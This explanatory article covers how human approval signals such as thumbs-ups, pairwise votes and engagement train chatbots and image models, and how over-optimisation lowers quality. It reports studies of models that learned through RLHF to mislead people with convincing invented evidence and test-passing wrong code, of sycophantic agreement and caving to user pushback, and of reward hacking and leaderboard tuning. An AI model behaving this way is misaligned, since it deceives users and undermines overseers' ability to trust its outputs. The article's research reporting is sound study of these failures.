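# Training generative models on human approval: how likes and engagement lower quality, and what expert judges add

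## How a like becomes a training signal

Developers build a chatbot or an image generator in two broad stages. They first train a neural network on a very large amount of text or images, then adjust it so that people prefer its outputs. This second stage, post-training, relies partly on human judgments. Some come from paid raters, and others come from users who press a thumbs up, vote for one answer over another, or keep chatting. The best-known family of methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the entry *RLHF* on the forum LessWrong, it uses human evaluations of a model's outputs in place of labelled data or a ground-truth reward. Critics worry that pushing a model hard towards approval makes its outputs flattering, repetitive or shallow instead of better.

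### From one click to the next version

Suppose someone on Instagram is chatting with an AI character and answers its latest message with a thumbs-up emoji. Meta runs such characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company took the underlying chatbot through 15 versions, in enough detail to trace most of the path from that thumbs-up to a training signal.

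Each thumbs up becomes a row of data containing the character's instructions, the conversation so far, the reply, and the number 1. A reply that got no thumbs up gets a 0, so a user who was delighted but didn't react counts the same as one who was bored. Meta trained a separate language model, usually much smaller than the chatbot, on many such rows to estimate the probability that a user would give a thumbs up to any given reply.

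Meta's engineers then took new requests from user traffic, had a chat model write several candidate replies to each, and scored the candidates. The main score came from a model trained on annotators' choices. Additional scores were the predicted chances that the user would give a thumbs up and that the user would continue the chat. If the best reply to a request reached a minimum score, it went into the training set for the next chatbot. After testing, that chatbot went live, and its users began giving thumbs up too.

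So the reply our user liked doesn't have to appear in the training data. The click slightly changes a predictor of clicks, which then helps choose among replies that no user has seen. Any mistake in what the predictor has learned about users affects all of those choices.

A thumbs up can also act on the model more directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added thumbs data as another signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment.

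### What counts as approval

An approval signal is any record that a person liked an output. The thumbs up is an explicit rating, as are the "love" reactions and thumbs down that Meta logged alongside it. A rating covers only one output, so it doesn't show what the user would have preferred instead. Some people also click far more readily than others.

Pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one, avoid part of this problem. How informative the pick is depends on the pair. The essayist Gwern, in an online comment, reported making 5,445 such choices in about a week for the image generator Midjourney, which uses them to adapt its style to each customer. He felt he gained little after about the first 400. Midjourney kept pairing images with nothing in common, such as a swimsuit photograph and a De Stijl painting, so his preference could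 reflect the swimsuit, the medium or the colours. He also calculated that a choice equally likely to go either way provides one bit of information, while one the system could already predict with 95% confidence provides less than 0.29 bits.

Engagement signals are records of what users do. Meta, for example, recorded whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and treated continuing as a sign of satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than a like, since the user has not said they liked the reply and may well have written again because it was wrong.

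Curation, the choice of which outputs to keep or share, expresses a judgment even when no one records a rating. For example, someone might generate four images, post the best one and delete the rest. Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* estimates that each best-of-four pick adds at most two bits of the user's intention to the final picture, and that five to ten rounds add at most 20 bits. If a developer later collects images from the web, the collection reflects these choices, even though the developer never asked anyone to rate the images.

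It also matters who is judging. A lay rater has no special training in the subject or craft. An expert judge is chosen for proven skill in it, and may edit outputs or write criteria for them as well as choose between them. Many people fall in between. Meta's main signal came from annotators it had trained, but training in a company's guidelines doesn't make someone a good judge of dialogue. OpenAI's "expert testers" are experienced model designers who know the company's written rules for model behaviour very well, but they aren't necessarily experts in medicine or fiction.

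### Three routes into training

The classic route starts with a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to predict the score that a new output would get. Comparisons contain no scores, only winners, so developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

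If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same votes as 2 and 1, so a comparison can show that A beats B but not that either is good. Scores for different requests aren't necessarily comparable either. Nie and colleagues ran into this when they tried to find difficult requests by looking for low average scores. Long conversations scored systematically lower whatever their difficulty, and the method over-represented role-play and romantic chats fourfold. They switched to looking for requests whose replies varied widely in score.

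With a reward model in hand, developers turn to reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's probabilities towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led, including into strange text on which the reward model has never had any human guidance. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it stood before this stage:

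objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each reply the trained model produces, one divides its probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, then averages the logarithm of this ratio across replies. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model.

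A toy example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference model gives a chatty reply 10% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the chatty reply one point higher. Moving to an even split raises the average reward by 0.4 points and incurs a penalty of 0.51β. At β = 1 the penalty exceeds the gain, and the optimal share of chatty replies is about 23%. At β = 0.1, with the same one-point preference, the optimal share is above 99.9%. The penalty measures only distance from the reference model, so it slows changes for the better as much as changes for the worse. In Meta's version, the reference was a moving average of the initial and intermediate models, so it shifted during training.

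A simpler method skips reinforcement learning. Developers generate several outputs per request, keep the one with the best score, and fine-tune the model on it as if it were an example answer written by a person. This is called rejection sampling, and Meta used it with the thumbs up in our example. Image models can be trained in a similar way. *Generating on Generated* (2025) retrains an image generator on its own pictures after filtering them with automated measures of how well each picture matches the request, how attractive it is, and how highly people would probably rate it. The filter is meant to keep out defective pictures, because repeatedly retraining a model on random samples of its own output makes it worse. No human looks at the individual pictures, so human approval affects the selection only through a model that imitates it.

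Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the ideal solution of the penalised objective above, the difference in reward between two replies to the same request equals

r_A − r_B = β × [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))],

where π(A) is the trained model's probability of writing A and π_ref(A) is the reference model's. Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves an expression that contains only the chatbot's own probabilities. Developers can then train on a file of preferred and rejected replies, raising the first relative to the second, and the tie to the reference model stays in the formula.

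Real products mix these methods. Meta fine-tuned its chatbot on selected replies, then used a light round of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it first used an online form of DPO and later switched to an algorithm that uses the scores of all the replies generated for a request. In a test on live users, the new algorithm raised Meta's measure of how widely people engaged by 1.5%. Meta kept predicted thumbs and predicted continuation out of reinforcement learning because it judged them too easy to exploit, and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

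Users' clicks can also influence whether a chatbot is released, even if none were used to train it. Before a full launch, both Meta and OpenAI give a candidate model to a random sample of users and compare the results with those of the current model.

### Why developers want users' signals

One attraction of likes is their volume. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, and no company could hire raters on that scale. Users also click in passing and for free, whereas annotators are paid to read whole conversations. Free ratings can still run short when the task is tedious. Gwern found it easy to enter Midjourney's daily list of top raters, and took this as a sign that too few people were taking part.

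Users also bring real requests. Nie and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same starting model twice, once on requests from the latest version's traffic and once on requests collected from earlier versions. The model trained on recent traffic did better by 10.6% on depth of engagement (how much people used it, among those who used it at all) and by 1.6% on breadth. This is decent evidence for using fresh requests, but it doesn't show that thumbs ratings measure quality, because the test also measured engagement.

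The last reason, and the hardest to dismiss, is that a joke, a poem or a companionable chat has no correct answer that a program can check, as a maths problem does. The reaction of the person it was written for therefore seems the natural thing to measure. But these reactions are noisy. Meta had three annotators independently judge which of two replies was more engaging. A reward model trained on their choices correctly predicted about 71% of the unanimous verdicts, up from 67% before training. When tested against a single annotator's verdict on each pair, it barely improved on the 59% it scored before training.

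### Slop, sycophancy and "slop collapse"

People agree that slop is bad but define it differently. The programmer Simon Willison, in *40 posts tagged “slop”*, reserves the word for AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", so his definition depends on how someone passes the content on. Merriam-Webster, which he quotes, made it the 2025 word of the year and defined it by low quality and production in quantity. Another writer in his collection defines slop as anything that takes more effort to consume than it took to make. Gwern describes it as low-effort, useless to the reader, and often flawed or in a model's default style. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text*, interviewed experts in language technology, writing and philosophy and found no agreed definition to start from. When they had people mark slop in texts, the yes-or-no judgments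 were somewhat subjective but correlated with more specific properties of the writing. Here the word means generated content that looks finished but adds little of value and is easy to produce in bulk.

Sycophancy is easier to identify because researchers can test for it. In a passage that Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Anthropic describes checking whether its chatbot Claude would push back, hold a position when challenged, give praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality. A sycophantic reply can be elaborate, well written and tailored to one person, so it isn't necessarily slop.

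"Slop collapse" is an informal phrase for a model's drift into uniform, crowd-pleasing, low-quality output under approval training. No author appears to have defined it. Colin Fraser comes closest in print with his remark, again in Willison's collection, that slop is about "collapsing to the mode", the most common value in a distribution. But Fraser was describing the content, not a training process.

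The phrase runs together three processes:

- Over-optimisation: training pushes a model so far towards a predicted score that true quality falls while the score still rises.
- Mode collapse: the model loses variety and gives much the same output to many different requests. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern's website, treats this as a side effect of preference learning and connects it to "AI slop" and "the Midjourney look".
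- Repeated retraining on curated output: the outputs that people or scoring models selected become training data for the next model, whose selected outputs train the one after. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) addresses this loop.

Existing terms add to the confusion. The essay *you are not immune to mode collapse* recounts that people first used "mode collapse" for image generators that kept producing the most typical picture, and later also for what happens when models train on AI-generated data. These processes can occur separately. A model can lose its variety while every reply remains good, and a reader who sees one reply at a time has no reason to withhold a thumbs up. Over-optimisation can happen within a single training run, without any generated data from an earlier model. The remedies also differ. A stronger KL penalty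 keeps a model closer to its reference model during one run, but it offers no protection if the reference model has already learned from the previous version's most popular replies.

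## Where approval and quality come apart

Approval can mislead a developer even when it is used only to judge which of two replies is better, and not for training. A reply gets a like when it pleases a reader and that reader bothers to click. Some readers never click, while others click before trying the advice or are pleased by a claim they don't realize is wrong.

### Who bothers to rate

In an invented example, 10,000 people read an accurate reply and another 10,000 read a flattering one. The accurate reply pleases 60% of its readers and the flattering reply pleases 50%. But flattery makes people more demonstrative, so 3% of the readers it pleases click "like", compared with 1% of those pleased by the accurate reply. Displeased readers never click. The flattering reply therefore gets 150 likes and the accurate one gets 60, so the reply that pleased fewer people receives two and a half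 times as many likes.

Nobody in this example misjudged anything. The recorded rate is the share of readers who were pleased multiplied by the share of those who click. The flattering reply therefore gets the higher rate whenever its pleased readers are more than 1.2 times as likely to click as the other reply's (0.6 divided by 0.5), and here they are three times as likely. A larger audience would only make the estimates of 0.6% and 1.5% more precise. A reward model trained on these clicks would correctly predict more clicks for the flattering reply and so score it higher.

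A developer who knew the two click rates could correct the distortion by dividing 0.6% by 1% to recover the original 60%. But the logs don't show how many silent readers were pleased. To find out, the developer would have to survey a random sample of readers, including those who never click, and some of them would ignore the survey too. Pairwise votes are less affected, although people who volunteer to vote may still differ from those who don't. The size of the distortion in a real product has to be measured, and Meta did find biases in its own thumbs data.

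### Before anyone has tried the advice

Users may rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turns out. Suppose a user asks whether to send her manager an angry email. The chatbot tells her that she has every right to be furious and polishes the draft. She gives the reply a thumbs up and sends the email. If her manager then stops speaking to her, the thumbs up stays in the data. Another user gives a thumbs down because the chatbot told him to wait until morning, and that rating also stays in the data, even if he is glad of the advice the next day.

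The gap between approval and quality matters less for code, because the user can run it at once. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the gap is worst in advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where what someone wants to hear often differs from what will help. They care about outcomes such as less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs, which may take days or weeks to appear and which companies rarely measure.

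Even a company that did follow up with users would face what reinforcement-learning researchers call a credit-assignment problem. If a user reports after three months that her working life has improved, the developer has to work out which of several hundred replies contributed, if any did. A thumbs up applies to a single reply and arrives within seconds, so these ratings are plentiful, and training tends to follow them.

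Rating replies one at a time also misses harm that builds up gradually. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users who became delusional over days or weeks of conversation with a chatbot that kept affirming their account of events. The users may have welcomed each reply when it arrived. The ratings also leave out other people affected by the advice, such as the manager in the example, who never gets to rate the email.

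Their paper argues for a new kind of product, an optional mode that developers would train and test for long-term well-being, so it doesn't measure how often users come to regret a thumbs up. The strongest evidence it cites comes from experiments in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the system. These experiments show that people can like a reply that does them no good, but not how common such replies are.

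### Mistakes the reader doesn't see

Delaying the rating wouldn't help if the reader never discovers that the reply was wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well ordinary raters notice errors. One group of crowdworkers marked specific faults in 900 outputs, mostly from chatbots, while another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered it much less.

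This could mean that raters don't care much about facts, or that they don't spot the mistakes. A second experiment supports the latter. Hosking and colleagues gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, collected crowdworkers' error reports, and then carefully checked a sample themselves. With no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of replies and the researchers found them in 20.3%. For authoritative replies the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%, and for cautious ones they were 7.1% and 12.5%. The cautious replies contained errors less often partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers reported errors least often in the authoritative replies, where the researchers found them most often, even though the crowdworkers' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

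The researchers checked about 300 replies, roughly 60 in each of five styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to only a few replies. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is far too large to dismiss that way. It shows the difference between careful and quick checking, which is separate from differences in taste between experts and lay readers.

Raters also gave confident replies higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. It isn't clear whether confidence raised the marks, since good answers may deserve to sound confident. Raters preferred longer replies up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. Their general impression of a reply, good or bad, also seemed to affect how they judged its specific qualities. When Hosking and colleagues substituted a reply that the same model had written to a different request, raters marked it as less factual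 as well as irrelevant, although its facts should have been no worse.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on judgments of this kind. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure separately how often the model was correct and how often people thought it was. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

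The question-answering model had two versions. One was trained with a reward model built from earlier judgments of similar arguments, and the other with a reward model built from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code in a pilot study.

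| Task and source of reward in Wen and colleagues | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but the models became better at getting people to accept wrong outputs. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on tests, and the wrong programs passed the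 tests the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the version written before training.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models did improve, and when they were wrong they misled people much less often. This makes it harder to blame reinforcement learning in general; the trouble came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness.

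The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each, and the statistical evidence for programming is weak (p = 0.049, from ten students). The time limit was also harsh, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. With more time, the readers would surely have caught more errors. But users seldom spend 15 minutes checking an answer before rating it, so the short limit is fairly realistic for approval signals.

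### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

The best-known evidence on flattery comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper first showed that five assistants of the time tended to go along with their users. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The paper then examined whether the human judgments used to train such assistants were a cause.

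GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies, from a set Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. But no single feature shifted a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

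In the second test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to compare replies that persuasively endorsed the user's mistake with replies that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

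Much of the preference behind the 95% figure may have been for fuller, better-written answers, because the bare corrections gave no reasons, while the researchers had picked each endorsement as the highest scoring of 4,096 attempts. That would explain why the corrections did so much better once they included an explanation. The 45% figure is more worrying because both sides gave reasons. Crowdworkers judging the same kind of pair usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access. They also didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their errors came from being persuaded rather than from wounded pride.

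Later work has narrowed the claim. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used an AI grader to score how much replies agreed with users in three collections of human choices. They took the share of pairs in which the winning reply agreed more than the losing one and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used and 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection designed to study diverse values, with judgments from people in five countries. Ties on agreement were the most common result in all three collections.

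Some of that preference for agreement is harmless, because users are often right and a good reply then agrees with them. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreement was still 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Public voters on Chatbot Arena heavily rewarded agreement in conversations where it does harm, while people recruited and questioned differently did not, so it is too broad to say that people prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement could mislead training, since a model may learn that agreement is rewarded without learning when it is deserved.

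Human choices may not be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 saved versions of open models from different points in training. The habit of dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version that had gone through any post-training. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers, so this finding doesn't show that approval caused the habit.

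### The case of LMArena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is the largest public test of these biases. It began as a project of the research group LMSYS. A visitor types any request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The site uses the votes to produce a public ranking. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the votes, and letting visitors write their own requests makes it hard for a developer to memorise the test. But a developer can still learn which formats and subjects win votes on the site.

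Surge AI reviewed 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters had chosen a reply that misquoted *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in finding free votes unreliable, and its staff's disagreement is only another opinion. Still, its complaint that voters reward replies that look impressive fits what Hosking and colleagues found under controlled conditions.

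The operators had already recognised part of the problem. In 2024 they introduced "style control", which adds a term for appearance to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + γ × (style_A − style_B).

Here style covers a reply's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists, and γ measures how much voters favour those features. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer replies and wins 60% of the votes because of it. The plain formula would rate it about 70 points higher on the site's scale. With the extra term, the calculation can attribute those 70 points to length and rate the models equally. LMArena made this adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

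The correction only works for features someone has thought to measure. Counting headings and list items does not correct for invented evidence, or for the 23-point preference for agreeing with bad moral claims. The correction can also go too far. If a model's replies are longer because they contain more useful information, some of the credit the model deserves will go to length.

Then, in April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. The experimental version reached second place on the site, while the released one later ranked far lower. Surge says that Meta tuned the entry specifically to top the leaderboard, and reports that when someone asked the model the time, it produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis without answering. One reply doesn't prove much about a model. The difference between the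 two rankings is better evidence, because it shows that a model the public couldn't get could rank high on the site.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, argued that the site's rules had encouraged this. A small group of companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. According to the conference version, one company tested 27 private versions. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

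The gain comes from publishing only the highest-scoring version. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if every version is equally good and the differences are luck. The gain is larger when the versions' scores differ more, and a gain of 100 points from ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. Some of those differences may reflect real quality. But if voters like lists and compliments, the version with the most of both has a better chance of being published, even if nobody at the company intended to flatter voters.

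Singh and colleagues had a stake in the matter, since they had submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, to the site. In a passage quoted by Willison, they say they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show Aya Expanse to voters less often than models that companies keep private. They accept that public voting can give a valuable signal when done well. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they wanted the voting site to keep every tested version visible, limit how many versions a company can submit at once, and explain why it removes models.

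In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it planned improvements but disputed several of the researchers' claims and defended the site's integrity. In response to the complaint about unequal exposure, it said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often have several of the best. This rule treats every company alike but still gives the largest ones more votes, so the reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than the concern about unequal data.

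### When warmth isn't a defect

A reply can be pleasant without being sycophantic, as Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) show in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. Researchers often measure "social sycophancy" by looking for validation, positive language, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Psychologists look for some of the same things when they measure conversational receptiveness, which means showing that one has understood another person's view while remaining free to reject it. For example, "I can see why you like the poem, but I think it has serious flaws" is receptive without giving up the criticism.

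Isley and colleagues studied posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the top-ranked comment said the poster was in the wrong. Among replies that gave this verdict, those with higher social-sycophancy scores were also more receptive (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers then had a language model rewrite the human comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. Training a model to score low on such a test might therefore only make it rude.

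They also asked 200 people to compare original replies with receptive rewrites. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher, and they thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was slightly stronger among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain it. Rewriting replies that a model had written raised ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because most were already fairly receptive.

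This evidence for warmth is itself an approval rating. Participants said which reply they liked and predicted which one a stranger would listen to, but nobody checked whether any poster listened or apologised. The rewrites may also have been more fluent than the originals, and this section has given several reasons to distrust a preference for polished prose. But both replies reached the same verdict, so participants weren't choosing the one that excused the poster.

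*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review, found that research on sycophancy did not test how people perceive sycophantic replies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined this using 3,600 Reddit posts with about 140,000 comments. Many users found the praise irritating, and some tested for it by giving the chatbot deliberately bad ideas. Others, including people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation and said that it helped. Users also worried that people in these situations were the most likely to become dependent on it. A thumbs up from such a user could mean either that the reply helped or that the user is becoming more dependent.

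Isley and colleagues found a way to separate warmth from deference. They presented each quarrel to a model twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account, and checked whether the model blamed the poster less when the poster told the story. A score of 0.5 means that who told the story made no difference on average, and higher scores mean that the model sided with the teller. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.49. Instructing them to be more receptive raised the scores to 0.56 and 0.54, so the added warmth came with some deference. When the models instead reached a verdict first and then rewrote their reply to be more receptive, the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much warmer. The test depends on comparing replies to two versions of the same quarrel, but a user who clicks "like" has seen only the reply to their own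 version.

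## How optimisation turns a small bias into poor and uniform output

Sharma and colleagues found that, in the human judgments they analysed, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A reward model with biases that small will usually pick the better of two ordinary replies. But training also uses it to find the highest-scoring replies among a vast number of possible ones, and those are the replies whose scores are most likely to be badly wrong.

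### Why the top scorer disappoints

Suppose a reward model's score equals a reply's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount from reply to reply. When a reply scores far above average, quality then accounts for about half of the excess and error for the other half. If a developer generates 1,000 replies and keeps the top scorer, its score will be about 4.6 points above average, on a scale where quality has a standard deviation of 1, but its true quality will be only about 2.3 points above average. That is still a good reply, and the top scorer out of 10,000 would probably be better. Random error of this kind reduces the gain from optimisation but doesn't make the output worse.

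Quality starts to fall when the reward model has learned a rule that holds only for ordinary replies. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 400 words and usually preferred the longer ones because they explained more. A reward model could learn that longer is better and be right about nearly every pair in its data. Optimisation then produces answers of 2,000 words, which score even higher because the data contained no human judgements of answers that long.

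Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention that optimised models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They treat this failure as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their experiment measured how far a developer can optimise a model before quality falls.

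### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They defined its score, which they called the "gold" score, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a chatbot against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

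One way they optimised was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n replies and the proxy picks one. The gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement over the original chatbot and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and this β has nothing to do with the β that sets the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how much true quality the first bit of optimisation buys, and β describes how quickly the proxy stops being reliable as the replies become more unusual. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is simply log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm.

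With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

| Replies generated for each request (n) | Distance d | True improvement R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

True quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 replies. By d = 4 it has fallen back to its starting level, even though the selected reply has the highest proxy score of 24 million. Choosing the best of only 16 replies achieves 90% of the peak gain, so a cautious developer loses little quality by stopping early.

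Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, then used it to predict what would happen up to 60,000. The prediction held up, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. For reinforcement learning, they found that a slightly different formula worked:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from its starting point for the same gain, so the same KL divergence can reflect much heavier optimisation with one method than with another.

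Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak. The widely used KL penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given distance from the original chatbot was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore helped no more than stopping early would have. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Collecting new judgments during training can also help, because a new reward model learns from the unusual replies the chatbot has started to write. The researchers calculated that dividing the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final quality. They assumed that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but tested neither assumption.

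The experiment leaves out human judges' errors. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the decline reflects only the reward model's errors in imitating them. Real users also make mistakes in their judgments, and new clicks from the same users wouldn't fix those.

### Later tests and attempted remedies

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. It found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. The paper also tested a correction for length, much as LMArena does in its rankings, but this didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

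More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. This peak grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from one million comparisons to ten million raises √log M by only 8%.

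Their theory explains why. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and if the quality of possible replies follows a bell curve, the best of a large sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. The theory also implies that developers should stop optimising once the KL divergence reaches a limit that grows in proportion to log M. Beyond that limit, the chatbot moves further from its starting point without any information to guide it.

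The formula fitted much better than formulas in which gains grow with M or √M, but for the smallest proxies the data couldn't distinguish √log M from log M. The researchers selected and reweighted existing replies instead of training a chatbot, and no humans took part. Even so, the finding weakens the argument that likes are valuable because there are so many of them.

A more accurate reward model does not necessarily lead to better output either. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found otherwise for fiction. They trained a gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the one with more votes as better, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller language models to imitate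 the gold model's verdicts and used them as judges to train story-writing models. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered straight away produced a story writer with a higher peak rating from the gold model. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a writer trained with a version of the same judge that had not been trained on stories had reached 542. A developer who picked the judge by its accuracy and trained the writer to the end would have ended up with a lower-rated writer than a developer who had not trained the judge.

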